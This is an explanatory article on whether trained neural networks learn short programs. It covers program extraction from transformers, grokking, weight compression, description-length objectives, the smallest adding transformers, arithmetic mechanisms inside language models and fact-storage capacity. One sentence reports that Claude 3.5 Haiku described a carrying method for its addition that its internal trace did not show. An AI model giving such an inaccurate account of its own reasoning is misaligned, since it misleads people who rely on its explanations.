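s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
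logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2 = project(op=(end symbol))
prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2)
```

The first two lines store, at every position, the symbol just before it. In the original list, they store 14 at the position of 23 and 23 at the position of 6.

Suppose the network has already written 14 and 23. The current symbol is 23, so the third line looks for a position with the note 23 and finds the 6 in the original list. The fourth line fetches that 6, and the fifth makes it the preferred next symbol. Special rules make the separator fetch the first number of the list. The sixth line slightly favours the end symbol, so the network writes it when there is nothing left to copy.

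The numbers must be different because if 23 appeared twice, two positions would have the note 23, and the fourth line would average the symbols at those positions. For lists where only pairs of neighbouring numbers are unique, the researchers extracted a longer program that looks for a matching pair.

Researchers had found this mechanism by hand years earlier and called it an induction head, and others had predicted it for this task. The library did not create the diagonal patterns, even though it contains both of the mechanism's selectors. Huang and colleagues also show the matrices before any named ones replace them, and the same patterns are there, although they are less clean.

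### Which networks had programs

For each task, the main results are for the network that did best on inputs longer than those in training. These inputs were up to three times as long, and a network counted as generalising if it got at least 90% of the longest ones right.

| Tasks | Decompiled where the best network generalised | Decompiled where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
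| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The formal languages are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets up to a certain depth. The three algorithmic tasks on which no network generalised were parity, addition and copying with repeats. These are the same three tasks for which nobody had found a RASP-L program.

These results fit the conjecture well, but the right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the networks had not learned their tasks. The best addition network was right on only 50% of inputs of the lengths it was trained on, and one formal-language network on only 68%, so there was little reason to expect either to contain a program for its task.

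Comparing networks trained on the same task is more informative. One four-layer network perfectly copied lists without repeated numbers at the training lengths but failed on nearly all longer ones, and the method could not decompile it. A two-layer network trained on the same task generalised to longer lists, and the method decompiled it into the program above. Networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights sometimes differed in the same way, so architecture does not explain such differences.

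The researchers trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups were not identical. On copying with unique pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three strings of bits and asks for the more common bit in each, none generalised but two could be decompiled. Generalisation and short programs were closely associated in these experiments, but each sometimes occurred without the other.

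All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different patterns of connections. The program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each computation, so it hides differences that don't affect the algorithm. Other tasks led to several programs; for example, nine networks that reverse a list gave four.

### Why lines are not bits

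A program of a few lines can still be very long in bits, since a single line can refer to a large matrix. The program for copying lists with unique pairs has nine lines. One of them combines the current symbol with the two before it, and the next compares these triples. The 16 ordinary symbols give at least 16³ = 4,096 triples, so the comparison uses a matrix with at least 4,096² entries, or about 16.8 million. The network's two layers have only about 1.6 million weights, again assuming the usual GPT-2 width. The matrix is a product of smaller ones, so it has fewer than 16.8 million independent numbers, but the program line refers to it only as `op=(c)`, which does not specify any of them.

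A line can also contain an unnamed function. In the five-line sorting program, the first line uses a matrix with at least 22,500 entries that favours numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the third applies a function that no library entry could replace. Huang and colleagues examined sample inputs and outputs and concluded that this function picks the strongest candidate, or the end symbol if no candidate stands out. Their explanation is helpful, but it relies on the manual inspection that automatic extraction was meant to replace.

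In the published programs, named parts replaced 34% of the selector operations, 30% of the operations that produce logits and 19% of the MLP operations. The rest are matrices and functions that somebody has to interpret. Many have an obvious pattern and could probably be written as a short formula, but until someone finds that formula, the program's length should include all their numbers.

Replacing parts with named ones can also make a program less accurate. Match accuracy stayed at 95% on average, but it fell from 94% to 86% in one counting program and from 92% to 80% in a program for the interleaved strings. The readable versions of these two programs would no longer pass the 90% test.

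A full description of the network must also list the inputs on which the program disagrees with it, as with `max(x)` for the largest of four numbers. If these are a random 10% of all inputs, identifying them takes about 0.47 bits for every input tested. For 2,000 inputs, that is about 940 bits, more than the 736-bit program for the most frequent letter.

Pruning also finds only a part of the network that is sufficient when the rest is held constant. If two heads do the same job, the method can remove one, and the program will not show that the original network used both.

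### What a failed extraction means

When their method fails to extract a program from a network that does not generalise, Huang and colleagues think the network probably relies on tangled rules of thumb that no short D-RASP program can express. They accept that the method can miss a program that exists, for instance when the network needs its full layer normalisation, but consider this uncommon in networks that generalise.

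Five of the 14 networks that generalised on the formal languages could not be decompiled, although all five answered every test input correctly at every length. Each of the five stopped giving the same answers when constants replaced the varying divisor in layer normalisation.

One of the five networks had learned nested brackets with a maximum depth of three. For maximum depths of two, four and twelve, the method found programs that compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. A short program probably exists for depth three too, and the method likely failed because this network relied on layer normalisation in a way that the method cannot express.

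Another of the five had learned strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Extraction may have failed because D-RASP cannot express this rule, since theorists have proved that a close relative, C-RASP, cannot. But the regular expression `[012]*02*` expresses it in nine characters, or 72 bits. The network's function therefore has a short description, even if its mechanism has none in D-RASP.

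The researchers also retried six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, this time requiring the programs to match the networks only at the training lengths. Three of the six could then be decompiled. Their erratic behaviour on long inputs had been the obstacle, and a compact program did describe what they had learned in training. For the other three, match accuracy stayed close to zero once the researchers had simplified the layer normalisation. These networks may have no short program, or may have one that depends on layer normalisation.

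## Whether training arrives at short programs

Training does not always find a short program, even when one exists. Some of the networks for which decompilation failed had the same architecture and task as others that contained a short program. The addition network shows both outcomes in a single run, because it memorised its training pairs thousands of rounds before it could answer new ones. Researchers call this delayed jump in performance "grokking".

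### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues tracked the run with two losses based on the key frequencies of the finished network. To compute the restricted loss, they keep only a constant and the waves in a+b at those frequencies in the logits. A low restricted loss means the Fourier algorithm can give the answers on its own. To compute the excluded loss, they delete only the key frequencies and test the network on its training pairs. A low excluded loss means the network can answer those pairs without the algorithm, presumably from memory.

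| Phase | Rounds of training | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The sudden improvement on unseen pairs therefore comes at the end of a gradual change. The Fourier algorithm forms over about 8,000 rounds, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly move. The network improves on unseen pairs only when it loses what it had memorised.

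Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. Both methods answer the training pairs correctly, but the Fourier algorithm uses smaller weights. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops sharply during cleanup. Networks trained with less weight decay took much longer to generalise. Those trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that makes a network less likely to fit accidents of its training data) never generalised. This may not hold in every setup, since Thilak and colleagues argued in 2022 that an instability in the training procedure can have a similar effect without an explicit penalty. The delay also disappears with enough training pairs, and the losses on training and unseen pairs then fall together.

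The penalty that made the difference is on large weights, not long programs. Musat's theorem connects weight size to program length only for looped networks and very complex tasks.

### The compressed size of the weights

Using the restricted and excluded losses requires already knowing the final algorithm. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* by estimating how far the weights could be compressed during training. They trained transformers of the same width as the addition network on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113.

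When weights are compressed with an ordinary file compressor such as bzip2, their compressed size hardly changes during training, because most of the digits in the weights are noise left over from the random starting values and the training procedure. DeMoss and colleagues therefore used lossy compression, which discards details that make little difference, as JPEG does for photographs. They looked for the most compressible weights whose loss on the training pairs stays within a set tolerance of the original loss.

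The method first replaces large matrices with products of thin ones, keeping only the strongest directions. A 512 × 128 matrix has 65,536 entries, but if ten directions are enough, about 6,400 numbers can replace it. The method then rounds all the numbers to multiples of a fixed step and compresses the result with bzip2. An automatic search tries different cut-offs and step sizes and keeps the smallest file within the tolerance. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

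In regularised networks, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks began to answer unseen pairs correctly. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size rose and stayed high. The pattern appeared for all four operations and at several tolerances.

Weight decay limits a weight's range but not its precision. A weight between 0 and 1 stored in steps of 0.01 holds about 6.6 bits. Halving its range saves only one bit, while making the steps a hundred times finer adds another 6.6. DeMoss and colleagues therefore added random noise to the weights during training, which makes very fine differences in their values useless, and penalised weight matrices that use many directions. The resulting networks were more compressible than those trained with weight decay alone.

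The penalty partly accounts for the small final size, because it encourages the kind of matrix that the compressor handles well. But it applied throughout training, so it doesn't explain why the size first rose. The choice of compressor matters more. When rounding was the only lossy step, the estimates were about twice as large, and the rise and fall did not appear in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay alone. The main results also used a generous tolerance, which allowed the loss to rise by up to 1. A network that was nearly certain of every training answer could therefore be replaced by one that gave those answers a typical probability of only 37%.

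Even after the fall, the networks were far from the size of a short program. DeMoss and colleagues apply a known guarantee for a model of complexity K that has seen n examples:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Their addition networks trained on 20% of the pairs, or about 2,554. For the 72-bit expression (a+b)%113 and a δ of 5%, the formula guarantees an error rate below about 13%. None of the compressed networks was small enough for a useful guarantee. Training had moved towards shorter descriptions, but this compressor found none that was remotely as short as the expression.

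### Making description length the objective

If a penalty on large weights only sometimes leads to short programs, one could penalise length directly. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. A lookup table needs few bits for the data but many for the model.

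Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared this objective with standard penalties on six formal languages, using recurrent networks, not transformers. For each language, they started from a network that already predicted the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities and checked whether further training preserved it. Their encoding lists the network's units and connections and writes each weight as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 has a short encoding, while the smaller weight 0.02234 has a long one because it is 1,117/50,000.

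No gradient exists for this length, so the search used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best. The table shows the results for correctly nested brackets of two kinds. L1 penalises the absolute values of the weights, and L2 penalises their squares, much as weight decay does.

| Objective | Network (bits) | Training data (bits) | Test loss above the optimum |
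|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 579 | 2,122 | 0.0% |
| MDL | 327 | 2,130 | 2.0% |
| L1 | 1,629 | 2,010 | 16.1% |
| L2 | 2,248 | 1,997 | 21.3% |
| No penalty, but limited size | 1,757 | 1,993 | 12.5% |

The L2 network grew by 1,669 bits and encoded the training data in 125 fewer bits, but most of what was added was useless on new strings. The MDL network also no longer predicted perfectly. It was 252 bits shorter, and the data took 9 more bits to encode. The shortest description of a limited sample is therefore not always the exact rule. When the genetic algorithm could change only the weights, MDL shortened the bracket network to 490 bits and kept its predictions perfect.

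Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent on three of the languages with L1, L2 or no penalty. For brackets of one kind, the encoded weights grew from 148 bits to around 5,000, while the test loss rose from 0.8% above the optimum to between 1.0% and 5.0%. Much of the growth in the weights is probably noise, because a tiny step can turn 1/10 into a fraction with many digits, which the lossy compression of DeMoss and colleagues would round away. The increase in test loss is better evidence that the standard objectives don't keep a network at the exact rule, although this increase was at most about 2% for the other two languages.

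### A short solution that training missed

Shaw and colleagues designed a description-length objective that gradient descent can minimise when training a transformer. A weight takes few bits to describe if it is close to one of a few shared values, or if the network works equally well over a wide range of values for that weight. They tested the objective on parity, for which they had already constructed one solution with their compiler, ALTA.

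| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction only | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks answered every training example correctly, but guessing would get about 50% on the longer strings. The objective ranked the networks correctly, since the compiled solution was more than 3,000 times shorter, but gradient descent didn't reach that solution from random weights.

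This failure differs from the one that Abudy and colleagues found. In their experiments, training on the standard objectives led networks away from a good solution they already had. Here the objective favoured the good solution, but training did not find it. Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network that only had to copy its input, where training also fell short. The trained network's shared values had merged into one broad cluster. The hand-made solution used several narrow clusters, so specifying each weight took much less information. They suggest that the merging may cause the failure and that a different training procedure might avoid it. Results from one task and one objective can't show that gradient descent always misses such solutions.

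### The smallest transformer that adds

A contest called AdderBoard directly compares weights that people choose with weights that training finds. Its organiser, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, asks for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry must answer at least 99% of 10,000 random sums correctly. It must contain a self-attention layer and write its answer one symbol at a time, feeding each symbol back in as input. The code around the transformer must be general enough to run a different task with different weights, so the code can't line up the digits or track carries.

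The contest began when Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest such network they could. Their networks had 6,080 and 1,644 weights. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry on the leaderboard had 62 weights and the smallest with hand-set weights had 10, and both answered every test sum correctly. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI research agent has since designed a five-weight version that passes the contest's test.

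Even the first trained networks were far smaller than a lookup table. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs of inputs, so a table would need more than 10²¹ bits, while 6,080 weights of 32 bits take about 195,000 bits. A network that size cannot have memorised the answers, so training can find a compact method for addition, though not the most compact one.

A transformer with five weights takes more than 160 bits to describe, however, because the weight count leaves out part of the program. The contest counts a weight once even if the network uses it in several places, and it does not count fixed position encodings. A similar contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also counts fixed numbers stored in the network. A full description includes the code, which contains the rules for sharing weights and the formulas that generate other numbers. The code for any of these transformers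 is much longer than Python's `a+b`, which takes 24 bits.

The small trained networks also needed a lot of help from their designers. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) reduced a trained design from 242 weights to 57 in twelve steps. After each round of training, they looked for redundancy in the weights and simplified the next design accordingly. Some simplifications were already visible in the trained weights. In one network, training had placed the ten digits on an almost perfect circular arc, and in another, a whole row of a matrix was close to zero.

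In the trained network, two matrices pointed in rather different directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.30. A network forced to use one matrix for both jobs still learned to add perfectly, so a more compact solution was available that training had not moved towards on its own.

The choice of examples also mattered. Sums such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, where a carry passes through every digit, almost never occur at random. When training included a moderate share of long carries and removed them once accuracy was high, about one run in ten succeeded at 75 weights. When it included many more early on and removed them on a fixed schedule, all three runs succeeded at 74. Zarechnev and Claude compare their 57-weight network with hand-set networks of 36 to 40 weights, and call the difference a "discoverability gap". Their network is nearly six times the size of the ten-weight network, but this ratio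 has fallen quickly as people improved their methods, so it doesn't measure a fixed limit of training.

### Simple is not always short

The experiments so far compare training with an ideal of short description. *Simple versus Short*, an essay on singular learning theory, argues that this is the wrong ideal even for a perfect learner. The learner in question is Bayesian. It starts with some probability on every setting of the weights and shifts it towards settings that predict the data well. With n examples, most of the probability ends up in the region with the lowest value of

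n·L + λ·log n,

where L is the average loss and λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity.

The learning coefficient, λ, depends on how quickly the loss grows away from a solution. If changing a weight by a small amount t raises the loss in proportion to t², that weight adds ½ to λ. If the change has no effect, the weight adds nothing. In simple models, λ is therefore half the number of weights that matter, which fits the idea that a simple solution is a short one. But if the loss grows only as t⁴, the weight adds ¼, even though the model still depends on it.

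The essay's example is a computer that sometimes misreads its own program. Suppose it reads one symbol wrongly with probability t, and a single misreading spoils the answer. The output probabilities are then off by about t, and the loss, which depends on the square of this difference, grows as t². If the computer instead runs the program three times and takes a majority vote, two runs must go wrong to spoil the answer. For small t, the probability of that is about 3t², so the loss grows as t⁴. The symbol now costs ¼ instead of ½. (The essay's general proof gives a weaker bound of ⅓ for programs that survive one error.)

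If two equally long programs give the same answers, the learner therefore prefers the one that corrects errors. It may even prefer an error-correcting program that is longer. Suppose each symbol of a 100-symbol program adds ½ to the penalty, for a total of 50. Now suppose 20 extra symbols set up the majority vote. They also add ½ each, but they reduce the penalty for each of the original 100 symbols to ¼, so the total is 35.

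This shows that a preference for simplicity can differ from a preference for short programs, but not that the two differ in transformers. According to the essay, the relation between Bayesian learning and neural network training is not understood, and nobody knows whether training favours error correction. The essay suggests a possible example in backup heads, which are attention heads that take over a job when a researcher removes the head that normally does it.

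A broader notion of description length may also reconnect the two ideas. The essay's author agreed, in reply to a comment, that a 2025 paper, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, had helped to do this. The connection is plausible because a number that tolerates errors can also be rounded more coarsely. Error correction could therefore reduce the compressed size of a network's weights while making its program longer, so the fall in compressed size that DeMoss and colleagues measured doesn't by itself show that training favors short programs.

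### An experiment that could tell them apart

In the grokking networks, the solution that generalises has smaller weights, compresses better and follows a shorter program than the memorised one, so its success doesn't show which of these properties mattered. The same is true of the permutation networks, where the 25-unit circuit they usually learn is both shorter and smaller than the 100-unit one. An experiment that separates these properties needs two solutions that fit the training data equally well but rank differently on weight size, compressibility and program length.

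One could train transformers to name the more frequent letter in strings of a's and b's that each end in one of m marker symbols. The experimenter would assign a or b to each marker at random and train only on strings in which the marker's letter is also the more frequent one. The network could then learn to count letters or to memorise the letter assigned to each marker. Test strings in which the marker's letter is the less frequent one would show which it had learned.

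Counting takes 144 bits in Python, as `max(x,key=x.count)`, however many markers there are. A random list of letters for m markers almost always takes about m bits, whatever the language. If training prefers short programs, networks should memorise the list when there are ten markers but count letters when there are a thousand. The exact switching point would depend on the language, but no reasonable choice of language would account for a difference of hundreds of bits.

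The experimenter could then change how large a solution's weights need to be without changing its program, for example by multiplying the markers' input vectors by a fixed number. Memorising the markers would then take smaller weights but no fewer bits. A third version could add noise to the weights during training to test whether networks move towards whichever solution tolerates it better.

Some runs should start from networks that already follow one of the rules, as in the experiments of Abudy and colleagues and of Shaw and colleagues. If a network that counts letters still counts them after training, but networks with random starting weights never learn to count, the obstacle is the search and not the objective. If the switching point changes with the number of markers but not with the scale or the noise, that would be strong evidence that training is biased toward short programs. If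 it changes with the scale or the noise, training is biased toward small or robust weights and often produces short programs as a side effect.

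## Rules, heuristics and stored facts in language models

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task chosen for them. A language model learns from text of all kinds, without anyone deciding in advance which rules it should find. Addition is a useful test case here too, because many language models can add and the rule, `a+b` in Python, takes only 24 bits. Researchers who have looked for this rule inside language models disagree about whether it is there.

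### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, without extra training in arithmetic. Their main results are for Llama3-8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so answers "226 − 68 =" in one step.

To find which components matter, the researchers ran the model on one problem but replaced a component's output with its output on a different problem. If the swap made the model favour the other problem's answer, the component was important. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer, and about 200 units per layer (1.5%) are enough for this.

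Many of these units follow a simple rule. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The units' contributions add up to produce an answer that no unit computes alone. For 226 − 68, a rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Adding a rule for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule for results from 140 to 160 would leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

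The identified components kept 96% of the full model's performance when everything else was fixed at its average output. Performance here means the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 most important units matched some type of rule. Deleting all the units of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type covers by an average of 29 points from 95%, and did less damage to other problems.

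The 96% shows where the model does its arithmetic, and the 91% shows that most of the important units have a recognisable pattern. Neither figure shows that the rules could replace the units. A match only required an overlap of more than 60% between the problems that activate a unit and those its rule covers, and many units don't activate on some of the problems their rule covers. The account also explains the model's errors only weakly. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

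In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics accumulated gradually during training, and the researchers found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced. The small addition network, by contrast, memorised its training pairs before it learned the Fourier algorithm.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested three models on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

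After GPT-J's first layer, the vector for a number a is close to a weighted sum of a and the sines and cosines of 2πa/T, for periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. The periods suit decimal numbers, since the circle with period 10 gives the last digit and the circle with period 2 separates odd from even.

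"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the model adds by the clock algorithm, combining the helices for a and b into one for a+b. Suppose each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the total, as in the small addition network, and all four circles count equally. For 36 + 59, the right answer, 95, scores 4 and 94 scores 1.12. But 85 scores 3.81, because only the circle with period 100 separates it from 95. The circles give 195 the same score as 95, so only the straight line can separate those two.

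To test the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and inserted a vector for the right one. Inserting the model's own vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. The fitted helix, which has nine components, raised it by 7.21. The nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore retains most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It did worse than the nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the vectors probably contain other structure too.

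In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a+b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. With all but 1% of the MLP units fixed at their averages, the model answered 80% of the tested problems correctly. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the remaining units with fitted waves in a, b and a+b, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

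Kantamneni and Tegmark's account mainly lacks an explanation of how the model performs the addition. They suspect that the layers use the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate that computation. The helix for a+b also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, perhaps because Llama's MLP layers have a different design.

### Approximate and exact paths

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network, similar to a crosscoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from a list of features, and followed how each feature affected later ones.

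The trace of the model adding 36 and 59 showed two parallel paths. One combined "about 36" with "about 60" to get a sum near 92. The other combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which the trace did not show.

The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised table. The model needs such a step because an MLP unit that receives a and b separately cannot detect, for example, every pair that adds up to 5 and no others. The unit adds a number that depends on a to one that depends on b, and is active if the total is positive. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers, so at least one of these totals must also be positive.

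The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of features. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. These tests are good evidence for the paths, but they don't show how complete the account is. The second network's reconstruction error was about 22%, and the researchers did not measure how much of the answer the simplified diagram accounts for by itself.

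### Do the accounts conflict?

These accounts overlap. A unit that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to numbers ending in 5 follows a pattern with period 10. One study can therefore classify a unit as a heuristic while another describes the same unit as reading the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the separate numbers into their sum, and heuristics or memorised tables could perform that step.

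Researchers disagree about whether a single short procedure lies behind the units. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied, each unit contributed one rectangle to the area under a curve, but someone examining the units one at a time might well have called them heuristics. On the other hand, some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, a pattern that a few waves do not describe well. One could settle the question by replacing the same units first with written rules and then with fitted waves, allowing both descriptions the same number of bits, and comparing accuracy.

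The published formula for the wave description has 27 adjustable numbers per unit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 4,587 units. At 16 bits per number, the full description would be about 2 million bits long, roughly 150 times shorter than the input weights it replaces. Although each unit's formula is simple, the full description is still about 26 times longer than a lookup table for the 10,000 sums, which takes only about 76,000 bits.

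The description is much shorter if it only has to reproduce the model's answers. For Llama3.1-8B, `a+b` and a list of about 200 exceptions take about 2,900 bits, assuming the wrong answers are also numbers from 0 to 198. GPT-J makes more mistakes, so its list takes about 22,000 bits.

As of 2026, how language models do arithmetic is still an open question. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts heuristic and structured accounts and says that a unified understanding is lacking. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines heuristic neurons on sums written in symbols, words and code.

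### Carrying in a newer model

Models that write one digit at a time have to solve a different problem, because they write the leftmost digit first but carries come from the right. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the combined value of the columns to the right of a digit, with some error, and rounds it down to get the carry. Take a shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. Measured in hundreds, the tens and units are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the first digit of the answer is 6. If the true value is 0.98 and the model estimates 1.01, it carries a 1 that it shouldn't.

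This predicts off-by-one digit errors, mostly when the number is close to a threshold, and they observed this pattern. In the last layer, the model's activity also shifts smoothly from one digit's region towards the next as the number grows. Even when the model wrote the wrong digit, the correct column sum and carry were often readable from that activity, and a check that compared them with the written digit corrected many errors.

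The study does not directly test the helix or the heuristics, and it describes the last layer without explaining how earlier layers compute the estimate. It does allow a short program to account for more of the model's answers. A program with this rounding error predicts which sums the model is more likely to get wrong, but since it treats the error as random noise, it would still need a list of the sums the model actually gets wrong.

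### Induction heads

The clearest short program found in real language models is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a document has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the latest word is "Ada", the head raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next word.

Huang and colleagues extracted a seven-line program from a small transformer trained to copy lists. The mechanism takes up five of those lines, or about 1,400 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the matrix that matches equal tokens would have 2.5 billion entries, but its code in the program would still be `k==q`.

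According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads are the main driver of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information and examples from its prompt. This short mechanism can therefore affect predictions in many kinds of text, but it is still only a sub-program because it has no effect when nothing earlier in the text matches.

### Facts that no rule covers

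A language model also has to reproduce facts that follow from no rule, such as people's birthdays. The entropy of a set of facts is the smallest average number of bits that can specify them. If a fact has M equally likely values and nothing else helps to predict which is correct, its entropy is log₂ M bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies whose entropy they could calculate. Each person had a pronoun and one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, all chosen at random. These choices take about 47.6 bits per person to record. The biographies also named the city where the person worked, which was always the employer's headquarters. The work city adds no bits per person, because one list of the 263 headquarters gives the city for every employer.

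The other facts have no such shortcut. By the counting argument, fewer than one in a thousand possible lists has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the entropy of the whole list, however many people it contains. Real facts are somewhat more predictable, since a surname may suggest a country, but a model still has to store whatever such clues don't predict.

The same reasoning gives a measure of how much a model has stored. Suppose a list has an entropy of a million bits, and someone who can consult the model needs only 300,000 bits to write the list down. The model, and any program that makes the same predictions, must then contain at least about 700,000 bits of information about the list.

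Allen-Zhu and Li used this kind of measurement and found that models of various sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight. When seven eighths of the training text was useless and the models saw each useful fact 100 times, they stored about a twentieth as much of the useful information.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings of 64 tokens instead of facts. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so each string had an entropy of 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits held no additional data.

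These figures depend on the architecture, the training and the kind of data. They are lower limits on what the weights could hold, because training may not find the best way to store something. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and measured only about 0.78 bits per weight.

### The gap for a billion weights

A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, to list. The table shows how much shorter a description of the model's function could be at each measured capacity. It assumes that training has filled the model with unrelated facts and that the capacity figures hold at this size.

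| Stored bits per weight | Shortest possible description | Largest possible gap | Weights ÷ description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (random labels) | 0.78 billion bits | 15.2 billion bits | 20 |
| 1 (facts seen 100 times) | 1 billion bits | 15 billion bits | 16 |
| 2 (facts seen 1,000 times) | 2 billion bits | 14 billion bits | 8 |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 3.6 billion bits | 12.4 billion bits | 4.4 |

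The gap is still billions of bits, but the weights are at most about 20 times as long as the description, compared with 100,000 times for addition modulo 113. Much of this gap exists because the weights are stored more precisely than the facts require. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights to 8 bits without losing any facts, which halves the ratio in the third row to 4. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

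A language model that stores even relatively few facts can't have a description as short, relative to its weights, as the one for modular addition. At a ratio of 100,000, the whole description of a model with 16 billion bits of weights would be 160,000 bits long. That would fit about 3,400 of the invented biographies and nothing else, whereas the model could hold roughly 40 million at 2 bits per weight.

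This calculation applies to a model filled with random facts, and nobody has shown that commercial models are full in this sense. Web text repeats some facts millions of times and others hardly ever, and much of it isn't worth storing. If facts took up only a tenth of the 2-bit capacity, the ratio could be as high as 80, provided that everything else the model does had a very short description.

### Many short programs and a large store

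One proposal is that a language model consists of many short programs plus a large store of facts. Bojie Li (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, dividing a model's weights into parts for facts, for procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and for language. Li argues that better training can fit the same procedures and language skills into fewer weights, but not the same facts.

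One study tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on about 1,400 factual questions. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variance. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within measurement error. If factual knowledge had followed the trend reported for general benchmarks, where smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, scores would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month.

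We would expect this if facts need a fixed amount of space, but the evidence has weaknesses. Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which may strengthen the relation with size. Developers of newer small models may also have chosen training text with fewer obscure facts. More importantly, Li assumes the three-way division and does not measure how many weights each part uses.

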